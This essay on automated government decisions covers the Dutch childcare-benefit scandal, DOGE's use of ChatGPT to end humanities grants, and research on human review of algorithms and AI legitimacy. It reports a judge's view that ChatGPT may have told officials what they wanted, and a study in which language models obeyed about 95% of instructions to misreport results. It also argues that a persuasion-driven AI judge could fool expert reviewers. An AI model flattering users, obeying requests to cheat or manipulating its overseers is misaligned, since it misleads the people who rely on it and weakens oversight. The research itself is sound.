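The Dutch state pays working parents part of the cost of childcare and requires them to pay the rest. For years the tax authority, which runs the benefit, made parents repay the whole benefit if they couldn't show that they had paid their full share. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000. If the parents could document only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, they had to repay the entire €10,000, which is 20 times the €500 they couldn't document.

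People made this all-or-nothing rule. The tax authority read it into the law, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents got into serious difficulty. Press reports give different totals, partly because they count different groups, such as parents who applied for compensation or parents the authorities later recognised as victims.

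From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to help decide which families faced the rule. This statistical system was trained on earlier applications and scored each new one, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

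The model and the repayment rule caused different kinds of harm. In a hypothetical example, an office handles 10,000 Dutch applicants and 10,000 without Dutch nationality, and 5% of each group have a gap of €500 in their records. The office checks 2% of the Dutch applicants and 10% of the others, so it finds 10 gaps among the Dutch applicants and 50 among the others. The table shows what happens if the office corrects only one of its mistakes.

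| | Dutch families repay | Other families repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality in the model, full repayment | €100,000 | €500,000 | €600,000 |
| Nationality removed, full repayment | €300,000 | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Nationality in the model, repayment of the gap only | €5,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 |

Removing nationality from the model shares the burden equally but ruins just as many families. A proportionate rule reduces the debts by 95% but leaves the discrimination in place. The checks also produce misleading records. In the original arrangement, applicants without Dutch nationality account for 83% of the gaps officials find, although both groups are equally likely to have a gap. An official who looks at those totals, instead of the share of checks that find a gap, will think the model was right to suspect these applicants.

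Fraud investigators came to suspect some of the best-known victims without using an algorithm, because they distrusted a childcare agency and treated its clients as a group.

The official findings put most of the blame on people and institutions. In February 2024, an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, published its report on how the state had fought fraud. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law in a hardened political and social climate, and that people's lives had been crushed as a result. According to the Dutch broadcaster EO, parliament shared responsibility for the suffering because it had passed bad laws that led to the harsh policy.

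The inquiry examined social security and benefits from 1992 to 2021, according to the Dutch government's response. An earlier parliamentary inquiry had concentrated on the childcare benefits scandal, and after its report the cabinet wrote of a "black page" in the history of Dutch government. Policy began to harden in the 1990s, so a risk model from 2013 can't have caused the hardening.

The harm was foreseeable here too. A speech in the Tweede Kamer (2024) on receiving the report said that nobody had acted on the warning signs, and that citizens who fought the system had almost no chance from the start. An appeal normally alerts an institution to a mistake, but when the highest court upholds the rule, each lost appeal seems to confirm that the institution was right.

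It is much less clear who decided that nationality should count. After the inquiry reported, members of parliament asked whether officials had deliberately used nationality to distinguish between people (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen*, 2024, question 1). In January 2025 they were still asking the government to make a final attempt to reconstruct how the model had come about and why officials had chosen its indicators, according to a letter from DG Toeslagen (2025), the finance ministry's benefits directorate. People can ask a clerk why he treats foreigners with suspicion, but once someone has built the same suspicion into a model, it can keep affecting families after everyone has forgotten whose idea it was.

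### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The American case did involve a language model. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. The federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled in May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, that the government had acted unconstitutionally. Her judgment describes in unusual detail how officials used the model.

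In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office. Both were in their twenties and had no experience in government or in assessing humanities projects. Fox took the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and looked for reasons to end them too.

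Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and be shorter than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he didn't know how ChatGPT would interpret it. Neither man read the grant applications. Reading 1,400 of them at an hour each would have taken the two men more than 17 working weeks, but the government sent most of the termination letters three weeks after the men first met the agency's leaders.

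ChatGPT returned "yes" for an edition of ancient Roman laws, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also returned "yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but "no" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature.

Some of these answers are wrong on any sensible definition of DEI, which is evidence against ChatGPT's reliability in March 2025. But the question made bad answers likely, because almost anything about human beings relates "at all" to diversity. The format made them more likely still, because a language model writes one token after another. Unless ChatGPT had reasoned in hidden notes beforehand, its "Yes" was fixed before it had written any explanation.

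McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them. This is plausible, given how much a sceptical hint in the question lowered models' accuracy in the test of past policies. But ChatGPT didn't always agree, since it answered no for some grants. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question.

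People had already decided that a connection with DEI was reason enough to end a grant, and nobody asked ChatGPT whether the government ought to do so. Congress had made nearly the opposite judgement. In the law that created the NEH, it told the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been under-represented. A project on a minority community could therefore lose its grant for being the kind of work Congress had asked the agency to fund.

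Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, had relevant knowledge and looked at DOGE's list, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on it. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component. He added that it was "your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent out the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McDonald saw some of the mistakes but had no power in practice to correct them, which is a different problem from the deference to software that experiments can test.

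The government argued in court that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the grant descriptions. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox had then copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets from which DOGE made its final list. The government couldn't identify any case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant. McMahon held that AI-generated classifications that a government adopts in its official actions are its own for constitutional purposes.

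She ruled that the government had broken the law in three ways. It had violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints it thought they expressed and because it associated them with the previous administration. It had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end. And DOGE had no legal authority over the grants.

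These findings would have stood even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications were coherent, because the government had deliberately singled out disfavoured ideas. A perfect classifier would have found those ideas more efficiently. The finding about DOGE's authority is a version of the standing claim, applied to two human officials. Albania's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it held that using a technological tool cannot transfer a public power.

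ChatGPT can't have been the reason for all of the more than 1,400 grant terminations, although *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) says DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs wholesale as the basis for them. According to the judgment, the government ended 1,057 grants solely because it thought they were related to DEI, and the lists combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by NEH staff.

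Ascher also points out that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually clear evidence of motive. Officials seldom write down that they are ending a grant because a book concerns a Black-led project. An automated process can be easier to scrutinise than a human one if somebody sees the record. In this case, the government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. The evidence about ChatGPT came to light among some 3,700 further documents after McMahon ordered the government to complete the record.

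The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grant money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* lists the case as ongoing, so a higher court may still reject her reasoning.

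### What a better machine would have changed

A far more capable system would not have prevented the scandal in any of the three cases, because people had settled the important question before the machine did anything. In Australia, such a system still could not have worked out what people earned each fortnight from yearly totals alone. In the Netherlands, a more accurate risk model would have found more families with gaps in their records, and they would still have had to repay everything under the repayment rule.

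Ascher suggests that agencies could use language models to find weaknesses in draft rules, as long as accountable officials can check the work. A capable model used this way might have helped with Robodebt, whose flaw is visible in a single worked example. If the model had compared the plan with the Social Security Act, it might well have found the flaw. Nobody has tested this fairly, and doing so now would be hard because current models were probably trained on accounts of the scandal.

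Another warning would also probably not have been enough. Australian officials had legal concerns in front of them, Dutch officials had warning signs, and McDonald told Fox directly that nothing justified ending a grant when the stated reason showed no DEI component. A model could at least have objected before ministers announced the policy and began counting on the savings. But a minister can ignore a model more easily than a tribunal, and can reword the question until it stops objecting.

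These cases don't support the ability claim, because two of the systems could not reason about values and the third answered a crude question in 120 characters. They are more relevant to the reliability claim if it covers the people and software together. A ministry that buys a better model still has the same deadlines, budget targets and reluctance to admit mistakes. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked fast so that government employees couldn't stall. The UAE's speed targets may put its ministers under similar pressure to treat objections as delay.

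Software made the failures larger in two ways. It repeated one mistake across thousands of files, which is the danger critics of the UAE's plan had pointed out. It also made it easy to act against people without looking at their circumstances. If an official had needed to spend a day collecting payslips for each Robodebt letter, the government would have sent far fewer letters, and the payslips would have revealed the mistake.

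How quickly the failures ended seems to have depended more on who the victims were than on the technology. The humanities grantees included universities and scholarly associations with good lawyers, and McMahon suspended the terminations in July 2025, less than four months after they were made. Robodebt lasted more than four years. Its victims each faced a fairly modest demand, often had little money and couldn't easily discover that thousands of others had received the same letter. Three cases are too few to prove this, but a government that wants early warning of a mistake can't rely on benefit claimants to sue.

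### Why scandals are a poor sample

Inquiries investigate disasters, so their reports leave out automated systems that work, such as one that has paid pensions correctly for decades. Someone who read only these reports would conclude that automated government always fails, and would conclude the same about hospitals, railways and human caseworkers.

Comparing the number of scandals about automated programmes with the number about caseworkers doesn't show which fail more often, because inquiries may be more likely to uncover one kind of failure than the other. Suppose 20 of 1,000 automated programmes fail badly, and 40 of 1,000 programmes run by caseworkers do. An automated failure tends to repeat the same mistake in thousands of files, which makes a class action easier, so suppose half of these failures lead to an inquiry. Caseworkers' mistakes differ from file to file, so suppose only a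 tenth of their failures lead to one. The public then hears about ten automated scandals and four human ones, although the automated programmes fail half as often.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. The NEH's acting chairman didn't know that DOGE had used ChatGPT, and the grantees couldn't have learned it from their letters, which gave general reasons and never mentioned DEI. If officials elsewhere quietly paste files into a chatbot, people may blame the resulting mistakes on careless staff. We don't know which bias is larger, so we can't use the number of scandals to judge whether machines or people make worse decisions.

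Scandals show what can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens. One case is enough to prove that a government can apply an unlawful formula for four years despite repeated rulings against it, or that an official's name at the bottom of a letter doesn't mean he made the decision. Anyone who proposes human review as a safeguard has to explain why it would work better than it did for McDonald.

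To learn how often automated decisions go wrong, someone would have to check a random sample of them. If experts re-examined 1,000 decisions and found that 3% were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. The Robodebt commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which could do this work. To find out whether automated decisions are wrong more often than caseworkers' decisions, the body would also need to sample decisions that caseworkers made without software, and to hide from the experts which decisions were automated.

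## Studies of officials who review or follow algorithmic advice

When critics say that AI lacks judgement or foresight, governments usually answer that a person will stay in charge. Most reviewers have more power than the NEH's acting chairman, who could not overrule DOGE even when he saw a mistake, but they can still accept bad advice or reject good advice. Researchers have measured both errors.

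### What the rules assume

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, and others let an official override the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" review, in which the official must also understand the algorithm and consider everything relevant to the case.

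Green concludes that people usually can't do the checking these rules require. One reason is automation bias, which can make an official miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow wrong advice even when the evidence contradicts it. The bias persists after training and instructions to verify the output. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

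Green also concludes that a promise of human review can shield a flawed system from criticism. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when the public grew concerned. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and that a court that distrusts a score shouldn't show it to judges.

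His first conclusion is a little too sweeping. He himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a risk model's errors. American judges also regularly reject algorithmic advice, so the question is whether they reject the right advice.

### Judges who override risk scores

In many American courts, a bail judge sees a risk score before deciding whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. A formula calculates the score from facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges rejected 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

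To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates a judge's skill at prediction from her leniency. Because cases went to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe, from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

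The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random when to override.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They made better use of facts it did not include, but overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so a high override rate is not a sign of good review. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release.

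A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm, finding that its advice made no significant difference to the accuracy of judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when they saw it and 30.1% when they didn't. So in most cases where judges appeared to accept the advice, they would have made the same decision without it.

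The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working without it imposed it in 25%. A harsher threshold produces more false alarms even if the tool ranks defendants better than a judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed, so the two studies conflict less directly than they seem to. The Wisconsin tool may rank people well but have a badly chosen threshold, or it may be a worse tool.

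Reviewers can also apply the same advice unequally. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read fictional cases, some with a risk score. Adding the score lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, with no evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing algorithm declined over time. These findings are good evidence against automation bias in courtrooms but weaker evidence about benefits offices, because judges are used to deciding independently and a caseworker with a daily quota may not be.

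### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

Whether review helps depends partly on how good the system already is. Suppose a system chooses between two outcomes and is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer overturns a share *d* of its wrong recommendations, but also a share *f* of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

*d* × (1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*

A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones would have these effects:

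| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 75% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 94.7% |

The reviewer improves accuracy when the system is mediocre, but lowers it once the system is right more than about 92% of the time. Her skill stays the same, but a better system leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly override.

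*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

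In one of these experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds, so they overrode some of its correct answers on reviews but corrected many of its mistakes on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

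The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as officials do when they grant or refuse a claim. In tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiments predate today's models and measured only performance. A government might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep a person accountable for the decision, but it should not then justify that person's role on grounds of accuracy.

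Reviewers may also pay less attention as a system improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that it costs more to keep people vigilant when failures are rare. If a system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves every file without reading it will pass a spot check of ten files about 90% of the time, so her manager may never notice.

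### Advice from language models

Advocates cited in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) say American states are increasingly using AI in benefit programmes, with little evidence of safeguards. The most relevant experiment, in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested caseworkers at non-profit organisations who help people claim food stamps and other benefits. The caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without a chatbot, and good chatbot advice raised this by 27 percentage points. But wrong advice cut their accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds, which would lower a score of 75% to 25%.

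A good chatbot could help these caseworkers a great deal, but they couldn't protect their clients from a bad one's mistakes, even on questions they would have answered correctly without it. The caseworkers advise claimants and don't rule on claims, so officials who are legally responsible for decisions might be more careful.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who consulted a language model got 71% of answers right, below the 75% that the model achieved alone. They had some ability to detect its mistakes. When the model was right, they moved towards its answer by about as much as someone who goes from 50% to 82% confident. When it was wrong, they still moved substantially towards its answer, by about as much as someone who goes from 50% to 69%.

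Reliance can also grow with use. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explains that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that judges a new system by its first month could therefore see faster work but miss the loss of vigilance. Measuring that loss in government would require studying officials over months or years.

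### Asking a machine to do something dishonest

A person in charge of a machine also decides what to ask of it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In one, 597 people observed ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Anyone who reported ten sixes got 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways:

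| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results were very similar in a version where another 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers' explanation is that vague instructions make cheating morally easier. A person writing a rule that turns a two into a six has to spell out the lie, but a person turning a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it.

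When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, they encouraged slightly more cheating from machines. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while four language models obeyed about 95% in the die experiment and 60% in the tax experiment. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each instruction reduced the models' compliance most, but it is hard to write such a ban for every task across a government.

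The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are obsolete, and newer ones may refuse more often. Participants also kept the money, which ministers normally don't, though they can gain credit for savings. Even so, a ministry that tells a system to "maximise recovered debt" may get conduct that no official would have put in writing. It may also lose the caseworkers who would have refused to carry it out, although having people in the process doesn't guarantee a refusal, as Robodebt showed.

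### The human record

Critics of AI have to compare it with the officials who would otherwise decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which irrelevant numbers and the wording of a question swayed judges. Asylum decisions vary greatly between judges, even when courts assign cases at random. Officials could also defer to advice long before machines gave it. In one early study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

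In the best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on past bail cases to predict what defendants would do if released. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones.

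In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The method could also reduce racial disparities. Even a program that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their general policy without their inconsistency from case to case.

These estimates depend on what jailed defendants would have done if released. If a strict judge jails 30% of defendants and a lenient one jails 20% of a similar group, the lenient judge's results are evidence about the people whom only the strict judge would jail. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the program, but judges often override such advice, which may be one reason risk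 scores have had so little effect.

One objection is that judges do more than predict. At sentencing, they also consider what punishment the offender deserves and whether it will deter others. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail decisions, where the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But even there, somebody has to decide whether to use the program to reduce crime or to jail fewer people.

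A reanalysis by Ashesh Rambachan, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes improved results. Whether replacing every decision would also help depended on how much one cared about each kind of error. People's record of prediction mistakes is therefore a strong argument for letting machines make some predictions, but it doesn't settle who should choose the goals.

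### Conditions for effective review

Reviewers need the authority to refuse, because they can't correct a decision they can't change. That authority isn't enough, since the bail judges had it in full and most used it badly. Authority over single cases may also be the wrong kind. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that many bad outcomes come from systems that work as their designers intended, because someone set the objectives long before a reviewer saw a case. For example, an official who checked Dutch repayment orders against the all-or-nothing rule would have found them correct.

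The evidence on whether more information helps reviewers is mixed. The best bail judges succeeded by using facts the algorithm lacked, but the same facts made weaker judges less consistent. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, telling people how confident the AI was or giving them an explanation made no significant difference. A reviewer probably gains more from independent evidence, such as a claimant's hospital letter, than from the system's explanation.

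Experimental evidence from lay people directly supports giving reviewers feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that people fell further behind algorithms when they didn't learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Judges seldom get such quick feedback, and they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A benefits office could provide feedback by slipping files with known errors into the queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

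The claim that reviewers need more time has the weakest direct support. Nobody can read an 80-page file in 72 seconds, and Spatola argues that time pressure turns scrutiny into routine acceptance. But none of the studies described here randomly gave some reviewers more time and measured how many more errors they caught. A tenth of the judges in the bail study outperformed the algorithm even though hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

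It may also matter whether people decide before seeing the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI decide separately, so that the AI can't influence the person, and that a second person settle any disagreement. In six existing datasets, including one on rearrests, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The researchers didn't test it in a working office, and it does worse than the AI alone if the AI is much better than the people.

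The bail judges differed so much that choosing good reviewers may matter more than any of these conditions. An office could score each reviewer's overrides and let only the best reviewers continue, but this would take many cases. Even with nearly 38,000, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but generally couldn't reliably identify which judges did.

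## Whether a machine's decision can be legitimate: arguments and opinion surveys

Good reviewers make decisions more accurate, but accuracy alone gives nobody the right to decide for others. According to the standing claim, even a system that judged every kind of case as well as a benefits office's best official couldn't rightly decide, because it would lack legitimacy.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) describes theories of legitimacy as accounts of why some people may hold power over others in a society of free and equal individuals. Philosophers have mostly developed these theories for states, and the paper argues that their usual answers fit automated systems badly. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes theories that judge legitimacy only by results, such as less crime, from those that judge it only by procedure, such as whether the people affected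 can understand a decision and take part in it. He thinks both matter, because results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and procedure alone could justify a respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions.

If only results counted, the system in the benefits office would be as legitimate as the office's best official. Anyone who objects to the system has to show that the procedure is flawed or that the results would get worse over time.

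### Reasons from someone answerable

According to *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, the duty in EU law to give reasons for decisions exists so that people can challenge them and courts can review them. Cofone (2026), in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that AI doesn't relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend their reasoning, and sometimes makes that duty harder to meet. His example is the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which the officials who reviewed flagged claims weren't told why the risk model had given a claim its score, so they couldn't defend the suspicion behind the decisions they signed.

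This argument allows someone to defend a decision they didn't make, as ministers do when they answer to parliament for thousands of decisions they never saw. Cofone's duty would be met if an official could examine the system's reasons, find them sound and defend them to the claimant. The argument does rule out systems whose reasoning nobody can defend.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) goes further, arguing that in many cases a human being should have to state the reasons, in reply to the applicant's arguments. This would require few staff. If an office decides 100,000 claims a year, 5% of claimants dispute the result and each reply takes an hour, the replies would take 5,000 hours, or the work of about three full-time officials. But an official who only rephrases the machine's reasons adds little, so she has to be able to conclude that the claimant is right.

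A Quebec court recently held that an adjudicator can't delegate the drafting of a decision, though it did not object to the use of AI for research or administrative tasks. Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* describes the case, in which an arbitrator used AI to draft the reasons for rejecting a health-care provider's claim for about $1.2 million. The decision relied on four rulings that did not exist, and the court set it aside.

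That is stricter than how many courts treat human assistants. American judges often let law clerks draft opinions, sometimes entirely. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (2026) explains that few people mind because an appeal court's ruling has authority once a panel with the power to issue it has met the formalities, and it hardly matters who wrote or signed it. On this view, an AI draft needn't be a problem if the judges have really adopted it as their own. The Quebec arbitrator plainly hadn't done so, since looking up the four rulings would have shown that they didn't exist.

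Software can also limit the reasons a human gives. American disability examiners must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, reports that the Social Security Administration once changed the program, but not the regulation, so that examiners could no longer use one rule to direct a decision. If a program leaves out a line of reasoning that the law allows, the reasoning won't appear in the file, and a court has no cause to ask why it is missing. A claimant may then receive reasons from a named, answerable person who never had the chance to consider the argument that would have helped her.

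### Judging the opinion, not its author

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that how a judge reaches a decision doesn't matter. He proposes a competition in which an AI and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's, Volokh thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge. He sets the standard at the average human judge because human judges aren't perfect either.

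He uses persuasion as the measure because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct, and nobody has an answer key. His AI judge would work in two steps. For each possible result *r*, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could, M(*r*). It would then choose the result for which

P(M(*r*)) is highest,

where P is how persuasive an opinion is to the panel. Volokh compares the final step to a promotion. A law firm checks an associate's drafts one by one until it trusts her judgement, and then makes her a partner and stops checking.

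An AI judge could answer the demand for reasons by writing a full opinion in every case, while busy human judges often issue a single line. Volokh concedes that the opinion might not describe how the machine reached its result, but replies that people often don't know why they reached their own decisions, and offer explanations afterwards that they hope will persuade.

This is true of people, but a stated reason is also meant to guide later decisions. If a caseworker refuses to excuse a missed appointment because the dying neighbour wasn't a relative, the next claimant can hold her to that, and so can her manager. A reason that has no influence on later decisions gives claimants nothing to rely on. It is not known whether a model's reasons have this influence. Researchers could test this by checking whether the reasons given for 1,000 decisions correctly predict the next 1,000. Rewording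 has large effects on some models' choices, which suggests that their reasons might predict poorly.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide. Their predictions would rest on correlations, such as those between patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the considerations that ought to settle the case. This objection relies on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, and it has the same weakness here as elsewhere in this debate. If the correlations gave the right answer every time, including in new cases, it would be hard to explain to a claimant what she had lost by having an AI decide her case.

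A bigger problem for Volokh is that a machine built to persuade may find the kinds of unsound argument that the panel tends to miss. Suppose experienced judges detect an unsound opinion 95% of the time. A human lawyer who writes one such opinion has a 5% chance of fooling them. A machine that can write 50 different opinions for the wrong result, and can predict which would work, has a 92% chance of finding at least one that fools them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), if the chances are independent. They won't be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. But Volokh relies on retired judges' long experience of resisting manipulation, and because all of that experience is with human persuaders, it would still be a poor guide to how well they would resist such a machine.

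His own essay contains a partial remedy. In an earlier stage of his scheme, the AI writes an opinion for every possible result and a human judge reads them all before choosing. An unsound opinion is much less likely to persuade a judge who has also read the best case for the other side. The remedy works only while somebody reads both opinions, and promoting the AI would end that.

The competition, which Volokh illustrates with ten tasks, is also too small to reveal rare failures. A system that goes badly wrong in 3% of cases would have a 74% chance of getting through all ten without such a failure. Several hundred cases would be better, and would cost little compared with a court system.

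Even a perfect result wouldn't answer the standing claim, and Volokh doesn't suggest it would. He says that AI judges would need special constitutional authorisation, preferably backed by more than a bare majority. So his test is about who deserves appointment, and humans must still choose to grant the power to decide. He also accepts that people may want to reserve a few decisions, such as those on abortion or gun rights, for a human council chosen for its members' wisdom and moral qualities.

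### Rule by the wise

Political philosophers have long asked whether the people who know best should rule. David Estlund, whose argument Danaher adapts, set out the case for it in order to reject it:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and we should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
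3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
4. So authority should go to the people who know best.

Replacing "people" with "systems" in the last three steps produces an argument for rule by algorithm, which Danaher calls algocracy. He thinks both arguments fail because a government that forces people to obey must be able to justify its procedures to them in terms they can understand, and superior knowledge may be impossible to explain. He argues instead that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and this reliance reduces the scope for both.

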